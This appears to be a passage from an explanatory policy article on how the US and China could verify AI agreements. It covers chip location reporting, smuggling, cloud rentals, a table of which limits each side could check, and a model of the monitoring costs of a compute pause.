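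Beijing might not trust chips that report their location to an American server. They would look to Chinese officials like a tool for enforcing export controls, which is what Avellar and Grunewald designed the method for. In July 2025, China's cyberspace regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected "backdoors" in its H20 chip, though Nvidia denied there were any. The two governments could each run their own servers and check chips in both countries, but American companies would then have to let their chips respond to Chinese servers.

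Smuggling distorts the count of China's chips from the start. If China declared its smuggled chips, American prosecutors could trace the sellers and close the route. If China left them out, it would break the agreement on the first day and might have enough undeclared chips for the training run in question. An amnesty for chips declared by a certain date would ease this problem, though members of Congress would probably call it a reward for smuggling.

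Rented chips cause a different problem because they can be in a third country. Suppose a Chinese developer rents 40,000 chips in a Malaysian data centre that an American company owns. Four such contracts would be enough for the secret run, and an agreement between Washington and Beijing would give neither the right to inspect the data centre. Auditors could check how much capacity each cloud company sold and to whom, which Avellar and Grunewald rate as moderately effective, but a developer can rent through a front company. The American restrictions of November make that more likely, because they give Chinese developers a reason to hide rentals that an agreement would require them to declare.

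Both governments would also have to learn more about their own companies. According to Delo's *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, no American federal law requires AI developers to report dangerous capabilities or safety incidents to the government. The US Commerce Department's AI testing centre, which Delo calls CAISSI, has a budget of only $15 million a year, compared with almost $90 million for its British counterpart. In China, many of the best experts work at institutes that cannot demand access to a company's model.

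### What each side could check now

| Limit | Could the rival check it? | Main way to cheat |
|---|---|---|
| No new data centre above 200 megawatts | Mostly, by satellite | Build several smaller ones |
| A cap on chips at declared sites | Yes, if inspectors can enter | Keep chips elsewhere |
| No publication of certain models' weights | Yes, since anyone can see a publication | Pass the file on privately |
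| A cap on the size of training runs | Only with new devices or constant access | Train while claiming to serve customers |
| Safety tests before release | Only with access to the model | Submit a different model |
| A cap on post-training | At declared sites, with the same new devices | Use a small, undeclared site |
| A halt to research on better methods | No reliable method | Work with a few chips |
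| Human approval of each military strike | No known method | Claim that an officer approved it |

Sacks's claim is therefore too sweeping. Either country could already watch the other build very large data centres, and inspectors could count the chips in them within months of an agreement. He is right about research and most small-scale training. Checking a cap on training runs would depend on devices that nobody has yet tested against a determined government. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that Cold War inspectors could tell a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one by its neutron emissions, but no instrument can yet distinguish a dangerous model from a harmless one in that way.

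Checking a pause would also get harder with time. In Gan's illustration, the follower is six months behind and would need 12 months to catch a leader that had stopped. Both countries keep adding chips during the pause, so after two years a follower that cheated could catch up in less than six months. The leader would have to discover the cheating and react within that time. With Gan's assumed costs, the pause no longer justifies the cost of monitoring after about 19 months. It lasts almost 32 months if monitoring costs half as much, and it never starts if monitoring costs twice as much.

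These figures describe an invented scenario, and different assumptions would change them substantially. The model still suggests that an agreement between equals is harder to police. If the follower had as much compute as the leader, it could catch up in 4.4 months, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. A common ceiling that let China catch up would therefore need better inspection than a halt that kept it behind.
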